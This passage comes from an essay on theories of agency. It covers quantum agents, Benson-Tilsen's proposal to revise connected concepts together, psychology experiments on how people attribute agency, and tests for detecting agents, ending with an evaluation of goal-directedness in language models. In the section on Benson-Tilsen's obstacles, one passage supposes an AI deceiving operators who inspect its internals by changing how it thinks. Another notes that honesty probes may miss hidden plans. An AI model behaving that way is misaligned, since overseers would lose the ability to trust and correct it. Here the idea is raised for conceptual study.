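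The adaptive memristor shows why the condition isn't sufficient. It meets the condition but only adjusts its own sensitivity, which Kagan and colleagues say doesn't involve learning.

### Why a purely quantum agent is impossible

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Emily Adlam, Kelvin McQueen and Mordecai Waegell require much more of an agent. It must be able to build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. They then ask whether a purely quantum system, meaning one that stays free of decoherence, could do this. Decoherence is the process by which contact with the surroundings makes quantum systems behave classically.

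Their main tool is the no-cloning theorem, which says that no physical process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in state 0, state 1 or a superposition of the two. Suppose a machine copies 0 and 1 perfectly. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to a superposition follows from what it does to each part. Given an equal superposition, it therefore produces two qubits that always match when someone measures whether each is 0 or 1. Two genuine copies would be independent and would differ half the time.

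An agent in this sense has to copy information from its surroundings to build its model. It also has to copy the model, so that it can compare actions by applying each one to a copy. If it took a quantum state out of its surroundings instead of copying it, the model would describe something that is no longer there.

Adlam and colleagues also consider an environment that supplies as many identical states as the agent wants. The agent can then build its model and try out each action, but it still can't choose reliably. Suppose a process performs action A when A clearly succeeded in the trial and B clearly failed, and performs B in the opposite case. Because the process is linear, in-between results generally make it perform a mixture of A and B rather than the better action.

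This result doesn't rule out any familiar agent, because decoherence occurs throughout brains and computers. It does count against theories that locate agency or free will in purely quantum processes, if agency there means modelling, evaluating and choosing. The impossibility depends on that definition. A system that turns its input straight into an action uses the input only once, so it needs no copies, and Adlam and colleagues accept that a purely quantum system could do that. If a thermostat is an agent, there could be purely quantum agents too.

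They defend that definition partly by arguing that a lookup table wouldn't work in a complex environment, because it would be too big and could only guess by interpolation for unfamiliar situations or goals. That argument is convincing. The short-sighted mouse, however, is a counterexample to their further claim that anything that always selects the best action must in effect predict the outcome of every action. The mouse can always choose the best action even though nothing in its policy fixes how likely the outcome is.

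### Self-determining agency

Yoshiyuki Ohmura, Earnest Kota Carr and Yasuo Kuniyoshi think the strongest form of agency requires more than modelling and choosing. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, they distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and what they call agent determinism, in which the agent itself initiates its acts. They say debates about free will and moral responsibility usually assume the highest level. They think Kenton and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo, and others who model agents from outside start from the lowest level and predict behaviour without explaining what initiates it.

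Ohmura and colleagues' own model has two levels of description. A higher-level feature, such as the average height of a robot's hands, depends on lower-level features, such as the position of each hand, and can't change unless at least one of those changes. This makes it hard to see how the higher level could cause anything. Ohmura and colleagues therefore add a sequence that selects which relation between higher-level features the system should bring about. For example, it might first select "left hand above right" and later "hands level". Feedback then moves the arms until the relation holds. They argue that the lower level doesn't determine this sequence, so the sequence can follow its own laws and cause later changes at the lower level without breaking any law of physics.

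Their complaint about prediction is partly right. Predicting an action isn't the same as explaining it, and Block's table shows how much behaviour could mislead us in principle. The complaint applies less well to Kenton and colleagues, who already go beyond prediction by asking how a system's policy responds to interventions.

It is much less clear that outside observers are missing a further level of agency. A real robot has to store the sequence somewhere, such as in a memory chip. If the lower level includes the chip, the sequence depends on the robot's physical state like everything else. Its independence seems to come from leaving the chip out of the description. Ohmura and colleagues also say that without a second level, the search for what started an act is circular or never ends. Davidson would reply that a person's reasons can start an act without anyone having to start the reasons.

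The structure may also be easier to build than the name "agent determinism" suggests. A thermostat could learn when people are at home and switch its target between "warmer than outside" and "the same as outside". Experience would change the target, and feedback would then change the room. Ohmura and colleagues could reply that the thermostat's maker wrote its learning rule. But they would then need to explain what makes a learning rule a system's own, since people didn't choose theirs either.

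## Revising the connected concepts together

Accounts of agency often have problems with some other concept. Frankfurt needed to explain what makes guidance a system's own, Kenton and colleagues' test depends on what counts as a policy, and most tests require someone to draw a boundary around the system first. It may therefore be a mistake to work on agency alone.

In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2023), proposes revising all the connected concepts at once. Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation. Someone reading a difficult text uses the whole to understand each passage and the passages to understand the whole, so a better reading of one passage can change how she reads the rest. Benson-Tilsen wants to treat "action", "goal", "control" and many other concepts in this way because he thinks nobody can design an advanced AI that does what humans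 want without better concepts for thinking about minds.

### What a precise definition can lose

Benson-Tilsen thinks our existing concepts are either confused or too narrow. His example of a narrow one is "utility function". He wants to describe an AI that regards itself as flawed, perhaps even in how it corrects its flaws, and that therefore welcomes correction from its makers. He finds the concept of a utility function captures only some of what he means.

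He gives a clearer example in a later essay, *Ah Motiva 2* (2025). Suppose that people want a parliament to settle questions about budgets and laws, including questions about technologies that don't exist yet. They aren't asking for a particular budget or law. An observer could rank the outcomes afterwards from the parliament's decisions, but to rank them in advance, she might have to simulate the debates. A utility function could match every decision and still leave out how the decisions are made, which is what these people care about.

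People who notice that a concept is inadequate can keep using it loosely, replace it with something precise that covers part of it, or drop it. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the second option with an imagined conversation about honesty. Someone hopes to make an AI safe by making it honest, and plans to train a second system to read facts from the AI's internals, such as where the cheese is in a maze. This training is possible because people can check where the cheese is. But the person originally hoped that an honest AI would reveal everything it was planning, including plans that involve ideas no human has had. The precise version of honesty solves a different problem, and the person may not notice the change.

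Dropping a concept is sometimes right. Benson-Tilsen thinks that AI designers can do without "anger", for example. But other concepts tend to come back under new names. If someone refuses to talk about goals but still wants a system that makes plans, something has to determine what the plans are for, and whatever does that is effectively a goal.

### Three obstacles

A careful person might respond by improving the concepts one at a time. Benson-Tilsen thinks that three things get in the way.

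One difficulty is that questioning one concept leads to questioning others. To improve a concept, an investigator looks at the statements in which it appears, but those statements contain other concepts. Benson-Tilsen's example is the statement that an AI which accepts correction doesn't optimise to deceive its operators. Suppose the investigator takes "optimise" to mean steering the world into a small set of states. If the operators are inspecting the AI's internals, the AI could deceive them by changing how it thinks. "The world" must then include the AI's own thoughts, so she has to revise that concept as well. After a few more steps she is questioning everything, and she will probably give up.

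People also stop noticing problems once someone has patched them. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An open box beside it holds a thousand dollars. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you an extra thousand, yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer. Benson-Tilsen thinks that the case points to a better theory of rational choice, but that people more often call it impossible and move on. Mele and Moser's definition of intentional action may be another example, since its use of the word "suitably" leaves the problem of deviant causal chains unsolved.

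Existing concepts are the remaining obstacle. If every question about goals assumes the usual idea of an outcome, every answer will overlook whatever that idea leaves out. Changing a single concept can make matters worse at first, because the new concept doesn't fit the old ones around it. Benson-Tilsen compares revising several concepts together to a climbing move in which the climber lets go of most of her holds and has to catch several new ones at once. He accepts that science normally advances by smaller steps, but suspects that here they would take too long. His suspicion is hard to check, because only someone who already had the better concepts could say how far away they were.

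### How eight concepts depend on one another

Benson-Tilsen lists about a hundred words, in 15 groups, that stand for concepts his method would cover. The table below gives rough descriptions of eight of these concepts. The description of optimisation is close to one of his, and the description of control follows Garrabrant. Other wordings would produce somewhat different links.

| Concept | Rough description | Relies on |
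|---|---|---|
| Action | Something that comes from inside a system's boundary and serves its goal | Boundary, goal |
| Decision | Selecting one of the possible actions, given the system's beliefs and goal | Action, possibility, belief, goal |
| Goal | The possible outcomes that a system's optimisation favours | Possibility, optimisation |
| Belief | A state that guides actions towards the goal in a way that suits one condition of the world and not others | Action, goal |
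| Boundary | The line between what a system controls directly and what it affects only through its actions | Control, action |
| Control | Being able both to bring something about and to prevent it, by taking different possible actions | Action, possibility |
| Optimisation | Controlling the world so that it ends up in a small set of possible states | Control, possibility |
| Possibility | What would happen if the system decided differently | Decision |

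The table contains only 17 of the 56 possible links between the eight concepts, but following them leads from any concept to any other in at most four steps. For example, action relies on goal, goal on optimisation, optimisation on control, and control on action.

A circle like this can be harmless. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 both contain both unknowns, but together they give x = 6 and y = 4. Davidson's interpreter similarly assigns beliefs and desires together. But x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 20 don't determine either number, because the second equation only repeats the first. Linked concepts also need independent constraints, such as verdicts on clear cases.

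We can also break the circles by taking some concepts as given. One concept is not enough to break them all, because action and boundary rely on each other, and so do decision and possibility. If we take action and possibility as given, we can define the other six in order, starting with control and ending with decision. Many formal accounts do something similar. A Cartesian frame, for instance, takes the agent's options as given, which is why it can't identify agents.

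### The steps of the method

Benson-Tilsen sums up his analysis of a concept in three questions: what it is, why anyone wants to talk about it, and how to talk so as to serve those reasons best. In more detail, an investigator would:

1. Collect clear examples, clear counterexamples, near misses, and cases where it is unclear whether the concept applies.
2. Find the core intuitions behind the concept, and look for examples that separate them.
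3. List the statements that the concept should make true, and note which other concepts they use.
4. Look for conflicts between these demands.
5. Ask whether the concept can be dropped. Benson-Tilsen added this step after Mateusz Bagiński pointed out that analysing a concept may make people reluctant to give it up.
6. Propose replacements, which may be narrower, more general or entirely new.
7. Restate the examples and statements using the new concept, and see which neighbouring concepts have to change.

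For the sixth step, Benson-Tilsen suggests describing a situation at length and then trying to compress the description. A chess beginner may need a whole paragraph to explain that one pawn defends a second, which defends a third, so that an attack on the first endangers them all. A stronger player calls this undermining a pawn chain, and having the concept lets her see it at once, without working it out.

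The investigator works on each concept only until she can use it to work on the concepts connected to it, and returns to it when they change. The method differs from ordinary conceptual analysis mostly in this order of work, because philosophers already collect examples and look for conflicts.

### Action, decision and the frozen policy

Benson-Tilsen suggests analyzing "action" first and then "decision". He doesn't carry out the analysis, but a short version shows what it would involve.

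Suppose a program has learned to play chess and its developers have since frozen its policy, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. It still seems natural to say that the program decides to move its queen.

Raising an arm is an action, unlike a spasm, and a judge's ruling is a decision, unlike the widening of her pupils. A driver who changes gear while talking seems to act, but perhaps doesn't decide to. It is unclear whether the chess program's queen move is an action or a decision.

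Intuitively, an action comes from the system and serves some purpose, and a system makes a decision when it chooses between alternatives because of what they would lead to. The frozen program chooses between legal moves, but not because of what they would lead to. If the organisers of a tournament announced that checkmate now loses the game, the program would still try to deliver it.

**Statements.** The following all sound plausible:

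- A decision is an agent's selection of an action. (Benson-Tilsen gives a version of this one.)
- Only agents act.
- People do some things out of habit, without deciding to.
- Deciding is something an agent does.

If deciding is an action, and every action needs a decision, nobody could ever begin to act. The statement about habits avoids this by allowing actions that need no decision, but then a decision can't be what makes a movement an action. The program causes another conflict. If it isn't an agent, the first two statements imply that its moves are neither decisions nor actions, even when a human champion would decide on the same moves.

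We could try dropping the concept of a decision and using "output that depends on input" instead. Then we could no longer distinguish a player who would change her game under the new rule from one who wouldn't. To restore the distinction, we would have to add that the output is there because of its effects, which brings back half of what "decision" meant.

It seems better to divide the concept in two. A system makes a selection when it produces one of several possible outputs in response to its situation. A process makes a policy choice when it adopts a rule because of the effects of following it, and would have adopted a different rule if those effects had been different. The frozen program makes a selection at every move, and its training made the policy choice. A woman who resolves to take the stairs every day makes one policy choice, then makes a selection each morning without thinking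 about it again.

The infinite regress disappears, because training and natural selection can make policy choices without themselves acting. Possibility also has two senses. "It could have moved its bishop" can mean that the rules allowed the move, or that training would have led to it if the move had been better.

Action is harder to settle. If an output counts as an action whenever it follows from a rule that some process adopted because of the rule's effects, the program's moves are actions, but so is a thermostat's switching. We also have to say whose actions they are. If we count only the program as the agent, it acts on a policy it didn't choose, but if we include the training process, part of the agent finished running before the game began.

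The exercise replaces an argument about whether the program really decides with two questions that have clear answers, and it shows that the remaining disagreement is about the boundary. That is useful, but it isn't good evidence for the method, because "selection" and "policy choice" largely follow a distinction that Kenton and colleagues already make between what happens on one occasion and the mechanism behind it. Better evidence would be a new concept that people who had never heard of the method found useful.

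### An untested method and a later attempt

Benson-Tilsen calls the method untested and unsophisticated, and says only that it is the obvious thing to try. In *Hints about where values come from*, he calls the essay "poorly written", meaning it does the minimum to get the ideas down.

Benson-Tilsen expects that an investigator who can't recognise bad concepts may propose many new ones that all contain the same mistakes. She may also start to doubt that words mean anything, and then reject every explanation because it uses words. A less obvious risk is that she will read her own mind into other systems without noticing. When asked what it is like to be a bat, Benson-Tilsen imagines a cloud of points in three-dimensional space. He thinks bats probably do represent space in three dimensions, but the picture came from his own sense of space, not from knowledge of bats. Similarly, someone who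 asks what a bacterium wants may assume that it wants things in the same way humans do, and question only whether sugar is one of them.

The method also has no clear stopping point. An investigator who revises "action" may have to revise it again after working on "boundary", and the changes may not get smaller. Benson-Tilsen's overall criterion is whether the concepts help people build an AI that does what humans want. This gives the work some direction, but biologists studying bacteria might need different concepts, and both sets could be good.

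Benson-Tilsen has continued the work in a 2025 series of essays on the idea of values. The second, *Ah Motiva 2*, explains why he prefers to start with several provisional concepts and let them shift, rather than begin with a definition. A precise definition would be easier to analyse, but he compares it to a small patch of a net, which can't do what the whole net does.

One of his examples is liking blueberries. He can value them only if he can refer to them, and he learned what they are partly by handling them. If his hands had been very small, the parts of his brain that find and pick blueberries would have developed differently. So he doubts that the value is located in one place, separate from his sight, memory and skill. In terms of the table, goals would depend on beliefs, and beliefs on actions.

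This is a reason to doubt the assumption, made in several formal accounts, that a goal is one component and the rest of the system merely serves it. Armstrong and Mindermann, for example, divide behaviour into a reward and a planner. But the argument shows only how humans come to have their values. A programmer can write a reward function in one file and a planner in another, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that a mind with a cleaner design might keep its values separate.

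The essay is a partial attempt. It covers values but not action or decision, and it doesn't produce a revised set of concepts that someone else could apply to a thermostat or a firm. In a discussion in early 2026, Benson-Tilsen said he had left AI alignment research.

### More modest methods

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method for revising one concept at a time, called explication, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). An investigator replaces a vague concept with an exact one, and judges the replacement by how similar it is to the original, how exact it is, how fruitful it is for stating general laws or theorems, and how simple it is. The similarity needn't be complete. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept of fish supported more generalisations.

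Kenton and colleagues' definition looks like a good explication. It is exact, supports a theorem, and is fairly similar to the ordinary concept of an agent, since it includes people and excludes rocks. If it excludes a chess program that most people would call an agent, Carnap could accept this, as he accepted a concept of fish that excludes whales. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject instead of solving the problem the old concept raised. The objection has some force here, because someone who wants to know whether to blame a firm may learn nothing from a concept designed for drawing causal graphs.

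Explication also requires exact terms, and Carey's objection suggests that "policy" isn't exact yet. An investigator could explicate "policy" next, and then the terms used to explicate it. This would accomplish much of what Benson-Tilsen recommends, but more slowly, and she would have something usable at each stage.

A hermeneutical back-and-forth, proposed in 2023, would interpret human-based accounts of agency in the light of life-based ones, and then the reverse. Their disagreements suggest how this could go. Life-based accounts can supplement Frankfurt's by explaining that a spider's guidance of its behaviour is its own because the spider's survival depends on that guidance. But a person on hunger strike also guides her own behaviour, even though it threatens her survival. So the life-based account also needs the norms of a way of life, which Barandiaran and colleagues already allow.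 One can then ask whether any animals have such norms too.

Going back and forth between the two accounts is manageable, and each step has a definite problem to solve. However, it can correct only mistakes that one of the accounts avoids. Both start from living things, so a firm or a program would count as an agent only by resembling an organism, and going back and forth wouldn't show whether that was a mistake.

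Another response is to accept that the question will stay open. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, argues that agency is an essentially contested kind. He adapts the phrase from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who applied it to art. Artists have to do something new, but their work isn't art if no possible audience could recognise it as art. Because artists keep testing this limit, nobody can permanently settle what art is.

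Walden thinks people are in the same position. He draws on Elijah Millgram, who describes humans as able to reprogram themselves for new ways of life. A person can become a comics inker or a professor of French, or invent a new role. But she can't do it alone, because a professor needs students and colleagues who treat her as one. When she tries out a new way to live, she offers a conception of agency that other people may accept or resist.

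Walden's claim that agency is unsettled differs from the claim that it is vague, since vagueness affects only borderline cases. It also differs from Millgram's claim that agency resembles Wittgenstein's example of games, which have no single feature in common. Games merely happen to lack a common feature, whereas Walden holds that agency is unsettled because agents, by their nature, determine for themselves what form their agency takes.

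Walden's conclusion is conditional on Millgram and others being right about human agency. Even if they are, it leaves more settled than it seems to, because on his own account the capacity to choose a way of life is a fixed feature of human agency that an investigator could look for. Which ways of life people will recognise remains open. The argument also applies only to beings that seek recognition from one another. Biologists may go on disagreeing about whether a bacterium is an agent, but the argument would not explain why, since bacteria do not keep inventing new ways to live.

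### Whether anyone is confused about agency

This effort would be unnecessary if the concepts were already good enough. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay objected that many of the concepts on his list belong to established fields, such as logic, probability, causal inference and information theory. The commenter would take those concepts as given, use them to define the confusing ones, and test the results on simulated agents.

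This would shorten the work considerably. For example, causal models could provide an account of possibility as what would happen under different interventions. But according to the table, the concepts of action and boundary would still depend on each other. The commenter admitted that the established theories may not be final, but thought that questioning them was unlikely to be useful.

*We are confused about agency*, an online post discussed in February 2026, disputes the slogan in its title. It notes that statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and other fields have all studied agency and share powerful concepts such as probability. Few people know all these fields well enough to see how they fit together. The post compares agency to life, which has some general principles and a great variety of mechanisms, and suggests that agency too may be many-sided rather than confusing.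 Its author is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong description.

People can be confident about which things are agents and still lack a concept that explains their judgments. One participant in the discussion said they had no trouble pointing out agents, and quickly classified a long list of candidates. They counted Amazon, a nematode worm and a rocket that steers itself as agents, but not evolution, and they considered a thermostat a very weak agent at most. Most of these verdicts sound reasonable, but the difference between the rocket and the thermostat needs explaining, because both correct deviations from a target by following a fixed rule. The rocket's rule is more complicated, and the rocket estimates its position from noisy measurements, but the participant didn't say whether either of these was the reason for the different verdicts.

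Another commenter took the slogan to mean that the leading theory, on which agents maximise expected utility, has anomalies and limits that suggest a better theory exists, much as anomalies in physics did before Einstein. On this reading, the slogan doesn't mean that there is no theory at all. A critic replied that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that there may be no tidy theory for agents with limited time and memory. The commenter's side answered that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits disappear. This is a sensible requirement, but as the critic pointed out, it doesn't show that a theory of limited agents exists.

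Benson-Tilsen argued that shared principles are weak evidence of understanding, because one could have said the same of biology before Darwin. The other side answered that biology before Darwin and his contemporaries had gaps in its central questions, such as where species come from, and that today's understanding of agency is probably more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800. Benson-Tilsen replied that after Linnaeus classified living things, a biologist might have said that the confusion was over and failed to imagine how much was still missing. He thinks that even a biologist in 1900 lacked basic concepts, such as gene regulatory networks.

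The comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers from the amount of existing work that no important concept is missing. It can't show that one is missing, though, because researchers may be unable to tell whether their field lacks a great idea or has none left to find. A specific question that is hard to answer with current concepts would be more persuasive, and one commenter suggested a candidate. Physicists can describe a ball's flight by saying that it follows, roughly, the path of least "action", a quantity that combines energy and time. The commenter asked whether any theory can rule out that physics itself is an agent that wants to minimise this quantity. Dennett's comparison with simpler descriptions gives a partial answer, since adding a desire to the equations predicts nothing new. A better answer would explain what a mouse has that the laws of physics lack.

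The two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests. The post's author agreed that nobody has all the concepts needed to make advanced AI safe, but would study specific ones directly, such as what it means for one system to trust another or let itself be corrected. Benson-Tilsen thinks this won't work, because an advanced mind may change itself, and one can't tell which of its features will last without understanding minds in general. His reply is a reason to study how minds change, but an investigator could start doing so without first revising a hundred concepts.

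## How accounts of agency can be tested

Doctors can check a new test for an infection by trying it on people they already know are infected or uninfected. Nobody has a comparable set of known agents and non-agents, so if an account classifies a thermostat as an agent and most people disagree, either the account or the people could be wrong.

An investigator can still test an account in several ways:

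- She can compare its verdicts with cases that nobody disputes.
- She can ask many people about many cases, and see how well the account matches their answers.
- She can build an agent into a simulation, and see whether a procedure based on the account finds it.
- She can use the account's verdict on a system to predict what the system will do when conditions change.

Prediction depends least on anyone's intuitions, because the system either does what she predicted or it doesn't.

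### Verdicts on the standard cases

The table below applies four accounts of agency to the seven cases from the beginning and to a frozen policy, such as a trained network that plays Go but no longer learns. Davidson's account requires that a belief and a desire cause and rationalise what the system does. Barandiaran and colleagues require that the system regulate its interactions in a way that helps to maintain the system. Orseau and colleagues compare agent and device descriptions of the system, and Kenton and colleagues test whether its policy would adapt. An asterisk marks a verdict given by those who proposed the account. The other verdicts are derived from the accounts' definitions.

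| Case | Reasons as causes | Self-maintenance | Agent or device | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | No | No | Unclear | No* |
| Thermostat | No | No | Borderline* | No* |
| Bacterium | No | Yes* | Borderline | Probably no |
| Mouse | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes* |
| Lookup table | No | No | Yes | No |
| Firm | Unclear | Possibly | Yes | Yes* |
| Human | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Yes* |
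| Frozen policy | Unclear | No | Yes* | No* |

Some of these verdicts need explaining. The rock is unclear in the third column because a rock that blocks a pipe by luck can pass if the observer starts with even odds. The firm might count as self-maintaining because its sales pay for the staff and materials that it needs to make more sales, and it sets its prices to keep this going. For Davidson, the frozen policy depends on whether anything inside the network plays the part of a belief or a desire. (MacDermott and colleagues' measure has no column because it gives a score for a chosen goal, not a verdict. Every case except the rock could score above zero for some goal.)

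All four accounts count humans as agents, which is reassuring but not very informative, because they were written with humans in mind. Cases on which the accounts disagree are more useful for testing them.

The sharpest disagreement is over the frozen policy, which Orseau and colleagues would describe in terms of goals and Kenton and colleagues don't count as an agent. Both could expect a frozen network that plays Go to play well under the normal rules, and to keep playing the same way if someone changed the rules so that the winner loses. Orseau and colleagues would use the first fact to decide whether the network is an agent, while Kenton and colleagues would use the second. Asking people whether the network seems like an agent wouldn't show which fact matters more.

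A bacterium keeps itself alive by swimming towards sugar, but would probably keep swimming towards it even if it were poisonous. The bacterium therefore satisfies the self-maintenance account, which requires that behaviour serve the organism's own goal, but probably fails the adaptation test, which requires that behaviour depend on its effects. A bacterium that learned to avoid the poisoned sugar would satisfy both, so biologists could at least find out which organisms the disagreement affects.

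### What people see in moving shapes

Psychologists have studied what makes people treat something as an agent. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. They showed it to three groups of undergraduate women.

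They asked the 34 women in the first group only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though by the end she was calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, usually people, although two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, such as one about a man who has arranged to meet a girl and finds that she has brought another man.

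The 36 women in the second group were told to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house to escape the fight or because it was frightened. The 44 people in the third group saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The first group provides the best evidence that people see agents without prompting, because the other groups had to answer questions about what kind of person each shape was.

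In all 33 of the first group's reports that describe the shapes as living beings, the shapes move the door, never the reverse. The reports therefore treat the shapes as the source of the movement, which is one of Barandiaran and colleagues' requirements for an agent. But they are all wrong, because the experimenters moved everything. A theory could therefore predict perfectly what viewers say about the film and still be no use for finding agents. Heider and Simmel were studying which features of the film produced the responses, not whether the responses were correct.

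The viewers seem to have detected real agency but wrongly attributed it to the shapes alone. If the story had required the disc to escape by another route, the film-makers would have moved it differently, so the shapes and the film-makers together pass the adaptation test, as a thermostat and its designers do. The viewers' impressions were still a poor guide to where the agent was.

It is also hard to generalise from one film, and according to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many researchers still use the original. Studies of infants use simpler displays. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested what 12-month-olds expect of a moving shape. In this group's experiments, infants watch a small circle repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle until they lose interest, and then the experimenters remove the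 obstacle. An infant who had learned only how the circle moves should expect another jump, whereas one who treats the jump as a way of reaching the large circle should expect the small circle to go straight there. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so their looking times can indicate which movement they expected. Gergely and colleagues concluded that 12-month-olds can interpret movement as the behaviour of a rational agent with a goal.

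The same group later reported similar evidence for 9-month-olds and interpreted it more modestly. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) compares two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." Only the second mentions a mental state. The paper argues that infants start with explanations of the first kind and extend them later. If so, infants can recognise goal-directed behaviour before they can attribute beliefs and desires, which is at least compatible with accounts on which an agent doesn't need beliefs or desires.

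Even younger infants seem to distinguish actions from other movements. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) reports on 3-month-olds who couldn't yet reach for things. Some saw a person reach for the same object wherever it was, and others saw the person reach for the same place whatever was there. The infants learned to attribute the matching goal, an object or a place, but not when the person's movements were passive. This design resembles the tests for telling goals from means, since it varies one possible goal while holding the other fixed.

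### A model of how people infer goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose a mathematical model of these judgements. It assumes that an observer works out how a rational planner would move if it had each possible goal, and then reasons backwards using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movements) ∝ P(movements | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a figure could be heading for cheese on the left or bread on the right. Both are equally likely at first, and at each step it moves towards its goal with probability 0.9. If it steps to the right, the probability that it wants the bread rises to 0.9. If it then steps back to the left, an observer who assumes that its goal never changes puts the probability back at 0.5. If she instead thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the figure changed its goal between the two steps, she puts the probability of bread at 0.7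 (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) before the second step, and the probability of cheese at about 0.79 after it. The two assumptions therefore lead to different predictions about what people will say the figure wants, and an experimenter can compare these predictions with people's answers.

Baker and colleagues compared versions of their model with people's judgements about simple animations. They concluded that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least for displays this simple, and are flexible about what form a goal can take. An earlier version of the model, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), also predicts how a figure will act in new situations, which is closer to a test by prediction.

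The model assumes that the figure is an agent, so even a perfect match with people's answers wouldn't show what makes something an agent. Baker and colleagues mention judging whether something is an intentional agent only as a possible extension. Orseau and colleagues address that question, but for an artificial observer instead of a human one.

Research on attribution is still useful for testing an account of agency, because it helps researchers decide how much to trust intuitions. If people readily see a bully in a cardboard triangle, their impression that a robot is an agent isn't strong evidence that it is one. They may also overlook agents that don't move around, such as firms.

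### Finding agents that someone has built in

An account of agency can be tested in a simulation because the investigator can know where the agents are, having put them there. Orseau and colleagues' experiments with paths through a grid and MacDermott and colleagues' cliff experiments are partly tests of this kind. Kenton and colleagues go further and prove that, under their assumptions, their algorithms recover the agents in any system.

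In one case with no agents, X causes Y and Y causes Z. The mechanisms don't respond to one another, so the algorithm correctly finds no decisions and no goals. In another case, a system makes two decisions in a row, but a human can override each one before it takes effect. The algorithm finds both decisions and assigns them to one agent.

These successes depend on including the right variables. If someone leaves the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its goal. If a decision is left out, the algorithm can label that decision's effects as decisions. Real investigators don't start with a complete list of variables, so a fairer test would have one person build the simulation and another choose what to measure.

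Testing an account on agents that someone has programmed also risks circularity, as Kenton and colleagues' proof did, because the programmer has to use some idea of what an agent is. A more informative test would be to build systems according to one account and look for them using another. For instance, someone could simulate cells that maintain themselves and see which of them a test for adaptation picks out.

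### Cases that should score zero

A procedure that finds agents everywhere would pass any test that contains only agents, so *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a preprint from January 2026, proposes control cases in which a system has no influence over what happens. It measures influence by empowerment, which is the most information that a system's choice of actions could carry about the later state of its surroundings. On a dry floor, a mouse that can go left or right has 1 bit of empowerment over its position. On an icy floor, where it ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75, it has about 0.19 bits.

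One control is a system with only one available action. It may move a lot, but it can't do anything else, so its empowerment should be zero. The preprint confirms this for sequences of one, two and three moves.

Another control is a system driven by an outside schedule. If a timer tips the floor to the left or right, the mouse slides down whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero. But an observer who mistakes the timer's setting for the mouse's choice will credit the mouse with 1 bit, because the setting completely determines where the mouse ends up. A small simulation in the preprint gives the same two results. The mistake is easy to make with an unfamiliar system. A timer inside the mouse would be an even harder case, because whether it counts as an outside schedule depends on where one draws the boundary.

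The same controls can be applied to other measures.

- For a system with one available action, MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero, because guessing at random already predicts the action perfectly.
- In the comparison of agent and device descriptions, every description should predict the only possible action equally well. The observer is left with her starting probability of one half, which means that she has learned nothing, not that the system is half an agent.
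- If an observer mistakes the timer for the mouse's choice, and the timer always happens to tip the floor towards the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues' score can reach 1 bit.
- The adaptation test handles the timer better. If someone moves the cheese, the timer keeps to its schedule, so the test finds no agent unless it includes a person who would reset the timer.

The preprint also simulates two worlds that are the same except that in one of them the effect of moving left or right depends on when the system moves. For a single move, median empowerment is 1.05 bits in both worlds. For two moves, it is 1.66 bits in the world where timing matters and 1.12 bits in the other. This is the expected result, because order can't make a difference until there are at least two moves.

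However, empowerment depends on what a system could do, not on what it does or why. A mouse that is indifferent to cheese has as much empowerment over its position as a hungry one. The preprint states that it doesn't establish anything about goals or real organisms.

### Separating ability from effort in language models

A poor result can mean that a system lacks the ability to reach a goal or that it isn't using its ability. Tom Everitt and six co-authors try to separate these in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as

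(actual result − random result) / (best result given the system's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The two mice that MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish each find the cheese 80 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The short-sighted mouse can't do better than 80 per cent, so it scores 0.3 / 0.3, or 1. The sharp-eyed mouse could find the cheese every time, so it scores 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

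The difficulty is finding out what a system could do. The researchers used tasks that they could divide into parts, and tested each part separately. In one task, a language model is given three, four or five simulated blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. One measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 measurements by 0.2 cm.

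The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. This showed how well the model should do if it measured as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was its only task.

In another task, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task also required them to build the towers, while the simulation replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes showed them distracting text from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these demands. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task.

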